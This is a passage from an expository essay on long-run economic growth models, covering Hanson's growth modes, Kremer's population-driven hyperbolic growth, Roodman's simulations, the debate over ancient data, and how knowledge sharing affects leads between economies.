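Over many steps of this kind, growth looks much like hyperbolic growth, even though the growth rate is constant within each mode. If output rises M-fold during each mode and the next mode grows F times as fast, then over many modes the growth rate rises as output to the power ln F / ln M. That power is 0.81 if growth speeds up 100-fold for every 300-fold rise in output, and 0.91 if it speeds up 150-fold for every 250-fold rise.

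Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to the data since 10,000 BC and got a lower exponent, 0.55. This is consistent with the staircase, because the exponent fitted to a staircase depends on where the data stop. Since the start of farming, growth has become about 60 times as fast while output has doubled about 17 times. Those two figures alone imply an exponent of 0.35, which is low because the industrial economy has grown so much without reaching another step.

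Roodman points out that if the steps continued forever, output would become infinite at a finite date, as it does on a hyperbola. For example, suppose every mode lasted eight doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. The present mode, with a 15-year doubling time, would last 120 years. The next would last 1.2 years and the one after that about four days, so all the later modes together would take less than 15 months. Output stays finite if the number of modes is finite, and Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series. He expected the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

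Nothing in a sum of exponentials starts a new growth mode. Taken literally, as Roodman notes, the sum implies that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took a long time to become visible. But in Hanson's sum, the industrial term, which doubles every 15 years, overtook the others in 1903. Six hundred years earlier it would have been a trillion times smaller, far less than one person's subsistence, so something must have started industry since then.

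Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum level of output, population density or technology. *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry* (Desmet and Parente, 2009) develops an example of this for England. In a larger market, customers can choose among more similar products, which pushes down profit margins. Firms must then grow to break even, and a larger firm can spread the fixed cost of an innovation over more sales.

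A size trigger of this kind means that returns are increasing. Suppose a faster activity becomes possible once output passes 1,000 units. An economy of 900 units grows at the old rate and an economy of 1,800 units at the new one, so the larger economy gains more than twice as much each year. Returns are constant within each step but increase from one step to the next.

Hanson also considers a random version, in which a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode. If the yearly chance of success is proportional to output, the sum of the yearly chances up to any date is roughly proportional to output divided by its growth rate. An economy growing a hundred times faster therefore has to become about a hundred times larger to reach the same sum. In this version each mode multiplies output by roughly the factor by which growth last sped up, which would explain why Hanson's two factors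 are of similar size. The timing remains uncertain, because output grows 22-fold while the probability that a new mode has been found rises from 10% to 90%.

Growth can accelerate without increasing returns if something outside the economy triggers the step to faster growth. The trigger might be a change in climate, or technology that improves independently of the economy, as in the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's model of industrialisation. In principle, an outside trigger has different consequences from one that depends on output. Suppose a plague halves output in an economy that doubles every 900 years. The plague delays the next step by about 900 years if that step requires a certain level of output, but doesn't delay it if the step depends on the climate.

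The constant growth rate within each step also needs explaining. Roodman shows that in a standard model where output feeds back into every input, including technology, steady growth requires the knife-edge condition described earlier, so it essentially never occurs. In the forum discussion, he added that he knew of no simple system of equations that produces growth in separate episodes.

Productivity growth may even slow down within each step. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and that this amount became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods. A constant amount is a shrinking percentage of rising productivity, so on this account the acceleration comes entirely from the moves between steps.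 World output could still grow at a steady rate within a step if population or capital grew fast enough, so this does not refute Hanson's modes. But it makes the cause of the moves more important, because returns within a step would be less than constant.

### Levels that add and levels that multiply

In a mixture, the activities grow side by side. The outcome is different if one activity sets the growth rate of another. Suppose x measures the skill of toolmakers and y the output of the people who use their tools:

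x' = a × x

y' = x × y

If a is 1% a year and x starts at 0.01, output at first grows by 1% a year. Skill doubles every 69 years, and the growth rate of output doubles with it. Output is growing by 2% a year after 69 years, 4% after 139 and 8% after 208. The formula for output is

y = y₀ × exp[(x₀/a) × (e^(a×t) − 1)],

where y₀ and x₀ are the starting values and t is the time in years. This is an exponential inside an exponential. Its growth rate has no ceiling, unlike that of a finite mixture, but output stays finite at every date.

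Each equation appears to have constant returns. Skill grows at a constant rate, and output would too if skill stayed fixed. But if output and skill both double, the yearly gain in output quadruples, so the two together have increasing returns. Whether reinvestment causes the acceleration depends on where the skill comes from. If toolmakers improve steadily regardless of output, the acceleration comes from outside, as it does from better technology in Aghion and colleagues' example of an explosion without a final date. If people spend output on improving their tools, skill is an input they can accumulate, and reinvestment has increasing returns.

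In that case growth can also accelerate more sharply. Suppose skill x improves in proportion to output y, so that x' = a × y. Once both are large, y is close to x²/(2a), so x' is close to x²/2, which is the hyperbolic rule.

Adding the levels' contributions together does not have this effect. If the toolmakers contribute a fixed amount of output per unit of skill, so that y' = b × y + c × x, then doubling both x and y doubles both x' and y'. The growth rate of y settles at a or b, whichever is larger.

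The distinction goes back to the 1960 population paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. As Roodman retells it, two groups growing at the same rate also grow at that rate when counted together, so exponential growth requires no interaction between them. Size affects the growth rate when people copy one another's innovations or compete for the same resources. Roodman also describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both. Its solutions are exponentials inside exponentials, which accelerate without ever reaching infinity. With only one stock, Lee's rule becomes the logarithmic rule from the earlier table of doublings.

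### Reinvesting a larger share

Growth can also accelerate because people reinvest more of what they produce. In the simplest growth model, which economists call AK and which the Foundation for American Innovation identifies as a basis of the explosive-growth forecasts, output is proportional to capital. Ignoring wear and tear, this gives

growth rate = share of output reinvested × return on the investment.

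Suppose investment always returns 10% a year. An economy that reinvests a tenth of its output grows by 1% a year. If the share then rises by one percentage point every five years, growth reaches 2% after 50 years and 5% after 200. Doubling the capital doubles output throughout, so returns are constant. The acceleration has to end when the share reaches 100% and growth reaches 10%. In practice it would end well before that, because people need to consume some of the output.

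In *Understanding Economic Growth*, Hanson attributes the Soviet Union's fast early growth to forced saving and calls this a one-time effect. He gives a similar explanation for most of Asia's growth in the years before he wrote, which he thought came more from additional capital than from higher productivity.

In his 1998 paper on the singularity, Hanson used this route in a theory of why growth has accelerated since 1750 and what further acceleration would require. He defined capital as anything that helps to make what people want, including skills and research results. Saving means using part of that capital to make more capital.

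Technology provides a list of possible projects, ranked by profitability, and people decide how many to fund. They prefer to have things now, so they require a return for waiting, and a higher one if they expect to be richer later. Hanson put the required return at about 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person.

Hanson argues that competition keeps even the best projects from earning far more than that. Nobody owns the right to a future project, so rivals race to start it as soon as it is barely worth starting. As a result, a technology that makes some already attractive projects much more profitable may have no effect on growth unless it also improves the least attractive project that anyone still funds.

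These assumptions give the economy a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, human impatience holds the return down. Better technology makes more projects worth funding, people save a larger share, and the return hardly changes. Hanson used historical growth rates to calculate the savings share and the return that his model requires.

| Year | Growth of total consumption | Share of capital saved | Total return |
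|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.4% | 7% | 6% |
| 1825 | 1.3% | 17% | 8% |
| 1905 | 2.2% | 25% | 9% |
| 1995 | 3.4% | 34% | 10% |

The growth rate rose more than eightfold over the period. The share saved rose about fivefold, while the return rose by only two-thirds. The table is not evidence for the theory, because Hanson calculated the last two columns from growth rates and assumptions about preferences. He also assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors receive half of the total return on their projects and the rest goes to others, such as people who copy a new technique. The growth rate for 1750 is very crude and comes from only two countries.

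The fast mode begins when the share saved gets close to its limit, after which only greater wealth can increase investment. With log utility, Hanson's standard assumption about risk, the limit equals the fraction of the return that investors keep, here one half. His equations give the following combinations at 1995's rate of population growth. The rows below the first are illustrations.

| Share saved | Return required | Growth of total consumption |
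|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14.4% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

Growth becomes 23 times as fast from the first row to the last, but the share saved rises by less than half, so the return has to become 16 times as high. A rising share can therefore explain a limited acceleration with constant returns, such as the one since 1750, but not much of the fast mode. Something else has to raise the return on nearly every kind of investment.

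Hanson's equations leave technology outside the model, so they do not determine whether that further rise would involve increasing returns. It would if past investment is what improves technology, because the economy would then earn a higher return per unit invested as it accumulated more. Returns need not be increasing if technology improves regardless of investment. In either case, technology has to keep opening up good projects as fast as the economy grows, or the return will fall.

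He doubted that any single technology could be broad enough to bring on the fast mode quickly, but thought the accumulated effect of all new technologies might. The share saved, measured against its limit, had risen fairly steadily for two centuries, and if that gradual rise continued, it would reach the limit around 2150. In a message of June 1998, he had forecast a new growth mode within 50 years, a century sooner, because he then expected another sudden step.

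## Ideas and population as a source of increasing returns

Hanson's theory of saving does not explain where better technology comes from. The economist Paul Romer argued in 1990 that people invest in it, much as they invest in machines. An economy where people do this has increasing returns, because ideas are non-rival.

Suppose somebody builds a second village next to the first, with the same number of people, ploughs and fields. The new villagers can use crop rotation as their neighbours do without having to reinvent it, so they harvest as much as the first village. Doubling all the rival inputs therefore doubles the harvest, which means returns are constant if methods don't change. But two villages also contain twice as many people who might find a better method, and both can use whatever either one finds. If the stock of ideas grows along with the people and the ploughs, the harvest more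 than doubles. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, credits Romer and Kenneth Arrow with the underlying observation that inventing a technology costs the same however many people use it.

Roodman illustrates this compounding with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can now add four units to each stock instead of one, which raises each from 2 to 6 and output to 36. By the same rule, the next generation raises each stock to 42 and output to 1,764. Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

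Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Growth then settles to a steady rate. Roodman finds it implausible that, as the model assumes, a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it innovates.

### Kremer's model of the preindustrial world

Kremer combined non-rival ideas with the older theory of Thomas Malthus, in which the food supply limits the number of people. Write p for population, A for the level of technology and T for land. Output is

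Y = A × p^(2/3) × T^(1/3).

Land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. Doubling the population then raises output by only 59%, so output per person, A / p^(1/3), falls. Kremer thinks the exponent of one third for land is on the high side, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had some work outside farming.

When people earn more than a subsistence income, more children survive and the population grows, and it shrinks when they earn less. Population therefore settles where income per person, A / p^(1/3), equals subsistence, so p is proportional to A³. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same subsistence income.

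Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of technology is then q × p, where q is one person's research productivity and p is the population.

Since population grows three times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = 3 × q × p.

A population twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is the hyperbolic formula from the beginning, with b equal to 1. It also resembles the earlier case of capital and research, with people in place of machines. Farming has diminishing returns to labour, but the ideas that extra people find more than offset this.

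Ashraf and Galor (2011) provide direct evidence for the subsistence step. They tested whether better technology made preindustrial societies richer or only more crowded, and found that it had no significant effect on income per person in periods up to 1500. They did not test the other half of Kremer's model, in which more people produce more technology.

China and India are an obvious difficulty for that half, since they had huge populations but produced little research for much of modern history. Kremer replies that research productivity may rise with income. If something other than better technology makes a country more crowded, its people get poorer, and each of them may invent less. With land's exponent at one third, total invention falls only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over the long run the problem disappears, because population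 grows in response to better technology and income stays where it was. The model also doesn't imply that a populous country will outgrow a small one, because a small country can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire.

### The regression

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with its growth rate until the next estimate. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.524 percentage points faster (standard error 0.026). The intercept was close to zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the coefficient on population would have been zero.

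The third column below applies the rule of 0.524 points per billion to some of his data.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth by the rule | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
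| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The rule fits well from 1500 to 1960. For 5000 BC it is too low by a factor of more than ten, but this hardly affects the regression because the regression measures errors in percentage points. The error is 0.03 points for 5000 BC and 0.44 for 1960, so the 92% mostly reflects the fit over the last few centuries. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but population explained only 62% of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82.

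Kremer considered several ways in which the result might mislead. Random errors in the population figures would bias the regression against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes growth up to the next estimate look too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. A variable could not replace population just by rising over time, because growth rose faster and faster. The calendar year, for instance, explains almost nothing. He did find that a variable growing exponentially with time could displace population for some choices of its growth rate. He thought few economic quantities had grown that way for so long, but the regression still cannot by itself exclude an outside cause that accelerates.

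One such alternative is that existing technology speeds up further technological progress, even without a larger population. For this to reproduce the history of population, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology doubled after the Second World War without any comparable rise in its growth rate. Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another at the end of the ice age, and found that those with more people had advanced further technologically by 1500.

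### Why the population trend broke

If the population growth rate is proportional to population, then population is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. With Kremer's coefficient and the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, the time left is 63 years, so population would become infinite in 2023.

Von Foerster and his two co-authors had found nearly the same curve in 1960 without an economic model. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts. Their formula was approximately

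population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99,

with the end at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. They explained the acceleration by communication. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, but people who can talk to one another form coalitions and improve their surroundings together, so more people may mean better conditions for each.

World population is far below the path that would make it infinite on 13 November 2026. The formula for that path gives more than 60 billion people in 2024. The United Nations estimate reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* is 8.2 billion, with a projected peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

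Population growth peaked in the 1960s, but according to SciTechDaily, population did not fall below the formula's curve until about 1993. It had been above the curve for decades, and it took years of slower growth to close the gap. In 1980, there were 4.45 billion people, while the formula gave 4.0 billion.

Kremer shows that the trend had to end even without a shortage of food or space. His simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, but people can only have children so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population begins to lag behind it, and income per person rises above subsistence. At first, the higher income makes population grow even faster. Beyond a certain income, people choose to have fewer children, for reasons that include the rising value of their time and of education. IBTimes UK also cites access to contraception, women's employment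 and the move to cities. Population growth then falls while income rises faster than before.

So growth itself ended the feedback from output to population that had driven it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

If technology grew in proportion to the number of people, it should have sped up a great deal after 1950, as world population doubled. In the industrial countries it did not. The economist Charles Jones concluded that Kremer's research rule is too generous and proposed a more general one:

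A' = q × p × A^φ.

Here A' is the yearly improvement in technology. With φ at 1, this is Kremer's rule, in which a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. With φ below 1, each further percentage point takes more people than the last. The growth rate of technology is q × p / A^(1 − φ), and it can stay constant only if p grows just fast enough to keep up with A^(1 − φ). In the long run, therefore,

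growth rate of technology = n / (1 − φ),

where n is the growth rate of population. If φ is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2%.

Economists call this kind of growth *semi-endogenous*. It comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If that number stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. If world population peaks in the 2080s, this slowdown would eventually follow, unless a larger share of people went into research or machines did some of it.

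The value of 0.32 for r comes from Bloom and colleagues' study of American research, the best-known measurement of how much harder ideas have become to find. In Jones's rule r equals 1 / (1 − φ), so φ is about −2.1, which means that doubling the level of technology takes nearly nine times as much cumulative research.

Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Roodman gives the example of computer chips: each improvement costs more than the last, but the world also has more to spend on chips than ever. In a farming economy, growth accelerates only if r exceeds the exponent of land, the same condition as for any fixed input. If land's exponent is one third and r is 0.32, r falls just short. The population growth rate in Kremer's model would then be proportional to p^(−0.04), so population would grow almost exactly exponentially rather than hyperbolically. If land's exponent is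 only 0.1, a figure Kremer also uses once he counts capital as a separate input, the growth rate is proportional to p^0.69 and growth still accelerates strongly.

Kremer had estimated the returns by assuming that productivity was growing by 2% a year in the leading economies and population by 1%, then looking for the research rule that would fit both these rates and the ancient record. His answer implies an r of 2, six times Bloom and colleagues' figure. But Bloom and colleagues compared productivity with research effort, which grew by about 5.5% a year as more people became researchers. Kremer compared it with the whole population, so he credited each extra person with progress that came partly from a larger research sector.

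One of Garfinkel's objections in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from recent data. This objection is serious because it leaves the theory compatible with a history of hyperbolic growth or one without it. But it is doubtful whether an estimate from modern laboratories applies to Neolithic farmers, who mostly improved their methods in the course of other work.

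### Roodman's simulated histories

Kremer's regression treats each period's departure from the trend as independent of the others. But with feedback, a shock in one period affects growth in later ones. A plague that kills a third of the people also removes inventors, and so slows growth for generations. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process itself and fitted the result to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total.

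A fitted model of this kind can generate alternative histories. In one set of 20, all starting from the same output of $1.6 billion, one economy took off by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. When Roodman ran 10,000 simulations, the actual path of output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so the model describes the whole period well.

Infinite output remained almost certain even with randomness in the model, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. These figures assume that the model is exactly right. Roodman reads them as a sign that growth with this kind of feedback is unstable, rather than taking them literally. In another simulation, he added natural resources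 that the economy uses up faster than they renew themselves, and output shot upwards as before and then collapsed.

The model can also be used to test whether the industrial revolution was unusual. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He did the same for other dates, using only earlier data each time. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the faster growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, any given three consecutive results would all be above the 90th percentile about one time in a thousand. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low.

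The runs are stronger evidence of a break than the 95th-percentile result for 1820, which would be weak evidence on its own. Growth was faster than a smooth hyperbola for a century, then slower and steadier than one for three decades, as one would expect if the economy had moved to a new, roughly constant growth rate. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model is not flexible enough to accommodate it.

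### How much weight the early figures can bear

Garfinkel objects mainly to Kremer's data. As far as he could tell, the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, which cover most of the farming era before Rome, came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Kremer's defence, that random errors hide a relation more than they create one, does not help much when a conclusion depends on one or two numbers. His table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth accelerated from an average of 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1, 50% more than he lists, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

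The main alternative to the hyperbola is Hanson's (2000) series of growth modes. He fitted them to De Long's series, which uses the same population figures as the hyperbola from 10,000 BC onwards, so both models depend on largely the same guesses about ancient population.

Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he thought that discarding them does not favour a sudden break, because the apparent slowness of growth in those centuries was also one of the main pieces of evidence against a smooth hyperbola. That leaves prior beliefs and two undisputed accelerations: growth has sped up since 1500, and it was faster over the whole farming era than in the hunting era.

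Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model gives innovation too much credit for growth in the farming era. Farmers cleared new land, accumulated draught animals, and received crops and livestock that had evolved elsewhere. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas fed a surge in the Old World's population. He regards this as a one-off event that hides the underlying trend.

The part of this objection about new crops is easy to answer, since a crop spreads much as an idea does. One farmer can give seed to another and soon have as much as before. Cleared land is a bigger problem, because Kremer's derivation holds land fixed, so that only better technology can support more people. If people were adding land, population could grow without new ideas, and its growth is weaker evidence of how many ideas they had. Kremer suggested that the settling of new land was one reason growth before 200 BC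 looks too fast for his rule.

### Telling a hyperbola from a series of exponentials

If growth followed a hyperbola, the growth rate should have risen throughout the farming era, whereas in Hanson's series of modes it should have stayed roughly constant until industry began.

In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.058% a year between 5000 and 1000 BC. Between AD 1000 and 1500 it grew by 0.094% a year, or 1.6 times as fast, from a base about twenty times as large. Kremer's rule predicts growth about twenty times as fast, Roodman's exponent of 0.55 predicts growth about five times as fast, and a single exponential predicts no change. Taken at face value, this rough comparison fits the exponential best. But the later period includes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Between 1000 and 1200, before both, growth was 2.7 times as fast as in the early period, which is about halfway between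 no change and Roodman's prediction on a logarithmic scale.

Garfinkel ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 and got much the same answer. His confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55, but includes 0, the value for exponential growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly arguing against an exponent of 1, and that rejecting it only shows Kremer had the speed wrong, because any exponent above zero makes growth accelerate and, if nothing intervenes, reach infinity. Christiano objected to the method, arguing that growth rates over short periods are mostly noise and that it is better to compare dates that are far apart. However, this again relies heavily on the estimate for AD 1.

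Shocks make the difference even harder to see. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions add quiet centuries and sudden spurts to hyperbolic growth, so one curve will fit a quiet period well and another will fit the spurt. Christiano simulated histories in which the underlying process was continuous and found that two spliced curves still fitted well.

Christiano discounts the good fit of three exponentials for the same reason. Such a model has more free parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks it fits the data since 1500 very badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look like that too. He sees no reason why the move from farming to industry should follow a neat formula, since the two kinds of economy differ in their energy sources, transport, institutions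 and use of organised research. Christiano thinks a long list of differences suggests gradual change, unless something made them all change together.

Newer data series have not settled the matter. Garfinkel examined archaeological estimates that he believed economists had not used before, some of which infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. He found the best-grounded data at least weakly inconsistent with a hyperbola. Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates can track population in periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. For output, the most recent long-run study is by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026). It finds constant yearly additions to productivity, which fits a staircase better than a smooth hyperbola, but it covers productivity, not the total size of the economy.

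The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Garfinkel considers a one-off transition about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola, and Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. If growth follows a hyperbola, the slowdown since the 1970s is a departure from a trend that might resume. If the industrial revolution was a single event, there is no such trend, so Garfinkel sees less reason to expect another explosion. Christiano concludes that, on either reading, history has contained enough acceleration to make more of it within a few doublings of output a real possibility, and that judging how likely it is requires looking at the technology.

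## What happens to a lead when knowledge stays local

Kremer ran his main regression on the population of the whole world, because techniques such as ironworking and the taming of dogs had thousands of years to spread. But if places can't learn from one another, each has only its own ideas to build on, so a place with more people or more initial knowledge should outgrow the others.

### Why no country has pulled away

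Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, finds it puzzling that no leading nation is vastly ahead of the runner-up. If knowledge has increasing returns, the country that knows most should also learn fastest, and its lead should widen every year.

His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. He attributes this difference to China cheaply importing what others had already worked out. He contrasts this with hominids, the branch of the apes that led to humans, which kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because practically none of the genes behind hominid brains reached chimpanzees. If those genes had spread between species as techniques spread between countries, hominids would not have got far ahead, however much each improvement helped with the next.

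Exponential growth needs only constant returns, so Yudkowsky's evidence that technology has made productivity grow exponentially does not show that returns are increasing. Under constant returns, if two countries are sealed off from each other and grow at the same rate, the leader's relative lead stays the same indefinitely. Steady growth therefore gives no reason to expect the leader to pull away.

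Under Kremer's research rule, a country with twice as many people improves its technology twice as fast. If two such countries with constant populations started with equal technology and improved it in isolation by 2% and 1% a year, the larger country's technology would be 2.7 times as advanced after a century. Small countries such as Belgium have not fallen behind like this, so either ideas cross borders, as Kremer assumed, or research doesn't follow his rule.

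China's catch-up is also hard to interpret. Constant returns can hold a lead steady but cannot close it, so something else must have contributed. It may have been imported knowledge or capital accumulation, which is Hanson's explanation for most of Asia's earlier growth. A country with few machines per worker gains a lot from each additional one.

### Two economies with and without sharing

Suppose two economies have no contact, and one has size 1.1 and the other size 1, where size stands for output and knowledge together. If both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays 10% ahead, even though the absolute gap widens from 0.1 to about 0.25 in 30 years.

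Now let both follow the hyperbolic rule y' = 0.03 × y².

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 6.29 | 4.00 | 1.57 |
| 28 | 14.5 | 6.25 | 2.32 |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

For two decades the lead in size hardly changes, and most of the divergence comes in the last two years. Throughout, the smaller economy reaches each size about three years after the larger one, under both the hyperbolic rule and the exponential one. The lead in size widens as the amount of growth in three years increases. If both economies eventually reached the same ceiling, the smaller would get there about three years late and the lead in size would vanish.

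Next, let the economies learn from each other. Write A1 and A2 for their sizes and s for the share of each one's knowledge that the other can use in its own research. Their growth rates are

k × (A1 + s × A2) and k × (A2 + s × A1).

The logarithm of the ratio A1/A2 changes at the difference between these rates, which is

k × (1 − s) × (A1 − A2).

When s = 0, this is the isolated case. When s = 1, both economies draw on the same pool of knowledge, grow at the same rate and keep their ratio of 1.1. At values in between, the ratio rises, but more slowly than in isolation for a given gap in size. At s = 0.9, it rises a tenth as fast.

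Sharing can go one way, since a leader might read everything its neighbour publishes and publish nothing itself. With k at 0.03, the possibilities compare as follows after 15 years.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither learns from the other | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | year 30 |
| Only the leader learns | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | year 20 |
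| Both learn everything | 20.0 | 18.2 | 1.1 | year 16 |

One-sided secrecy gives the leader by far the largest relative lead, but leaves it less than a third as large as it would be under full exchange, because its neighbour stays small and has fewer useful ideas for the leader to learn from. A leader would therefore choose secrecy only if it cared more about being ahead than about being rich.

In this version, sharing can keep a lead from growing but never closes it. To catch up, the follower must adopt techniques the leader already uses, by buying machines, hiring engineers or stealing plans. If this closes a fraction c of the gap each year, it adds c × (A1 − A2) to the follower's yearly gain. Even a small c can have a large effect. A follower at a fifth of the leader's level that closes 1.25% of the gap each year grows five percentage points faster than it otherwise would, which is the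 difference between China's growth and Australia's.

When the lead is small, both economies have nearly the same size, A, and the lead grows only if

k × (1 − s) × A > c.

Suppose half of each economy's knowledge is useful to the other, the follower closes 5% of the gap each year by copying, and k is 0.03. A small lead then shrinks while the economies are smaller than 3.3, the size at which they grow by 15% a year, and widens once they are larger. Under constant returns, any amount of copying closes the gap, whatever the economies' size.

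So the small leads countries have had in the past are a poor guide to leads in a much faster economy, unless copying speeds up too. If human engineers still need a year to work out how a rival's machine works, c stays constant while A rises, and the inequality eventually holds. But followers might have machines that copy as quickly as the leader's machines invent. If c rises in proportion to A, a lead that is shrinking now will keep shrinking.

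### Five regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Kremer (1993) uses this separation as a natural experiment in which s and c were close to zero for more than 11,000 years. He assumes that every region began with similar technology and population density. His model predicts that the larger regions would move ahead, because they had more inventors. If technology had instead improved at the same pace everywhere, regardless of population, densities would have stayed similar.

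| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | |

By 1500, the ranking of regions from most to least technologically advanced was the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which was also their order by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. The population of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

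If land area were unrelated to technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 if Flinders Island is counted. But five regions are a tiny sample, and Kremer left out other isolated peoples. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Jared Diamond article in Discover that he relied on for Tasmania, mentions Polynesian islanders and a group in north-west Greenland who believed they were the only people in the world.

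The odds also concern only a random order. The main alternative is that other things that go together with land area could have helped technology. Diamond later argued in a book, according to a summary of *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, that Eurasia's size and common climate made it easy to share crops, animals and techniques. That explanation still relies on shared knowledge, but the ease of sharing matters as well as the number of people. Iyigun (2001), in *Geography, Demography, and Early Development*, proposes a different cause. In his model, rich natural resources and a mild climate help people live longer. They respond by having more children and investing more in each, and the growing, better-educated population then produces better technology. If he is right, geography accounts for both the population and much of the technology.

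Kremer's attempt to predict actual densities gives mixed results. He set one parameter, the strength of population's effect on growth, so that the model matched the Old World's density. The model then correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania stayed near their starting density despite a hundredfold difference in land area, though over half of Australia is desert, so the density on its usable land was probably higher than the raw figure. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Kremer raises it to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region.

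The fitted number is also implausibly high. It is about six times the coefficient from Kremer's regression on world population, and it implies that the Old World was growing by nearly 1.4% a year in 1500. His estimate for the world at that time is 0.25%. Kremer calls his assumptions "heroic" and is surprised that such a crude model does this well. The ranking of the regions is better evidence than the calibration, but regions that grew at different steady rates for geographical reasons could have produced the same ranking.

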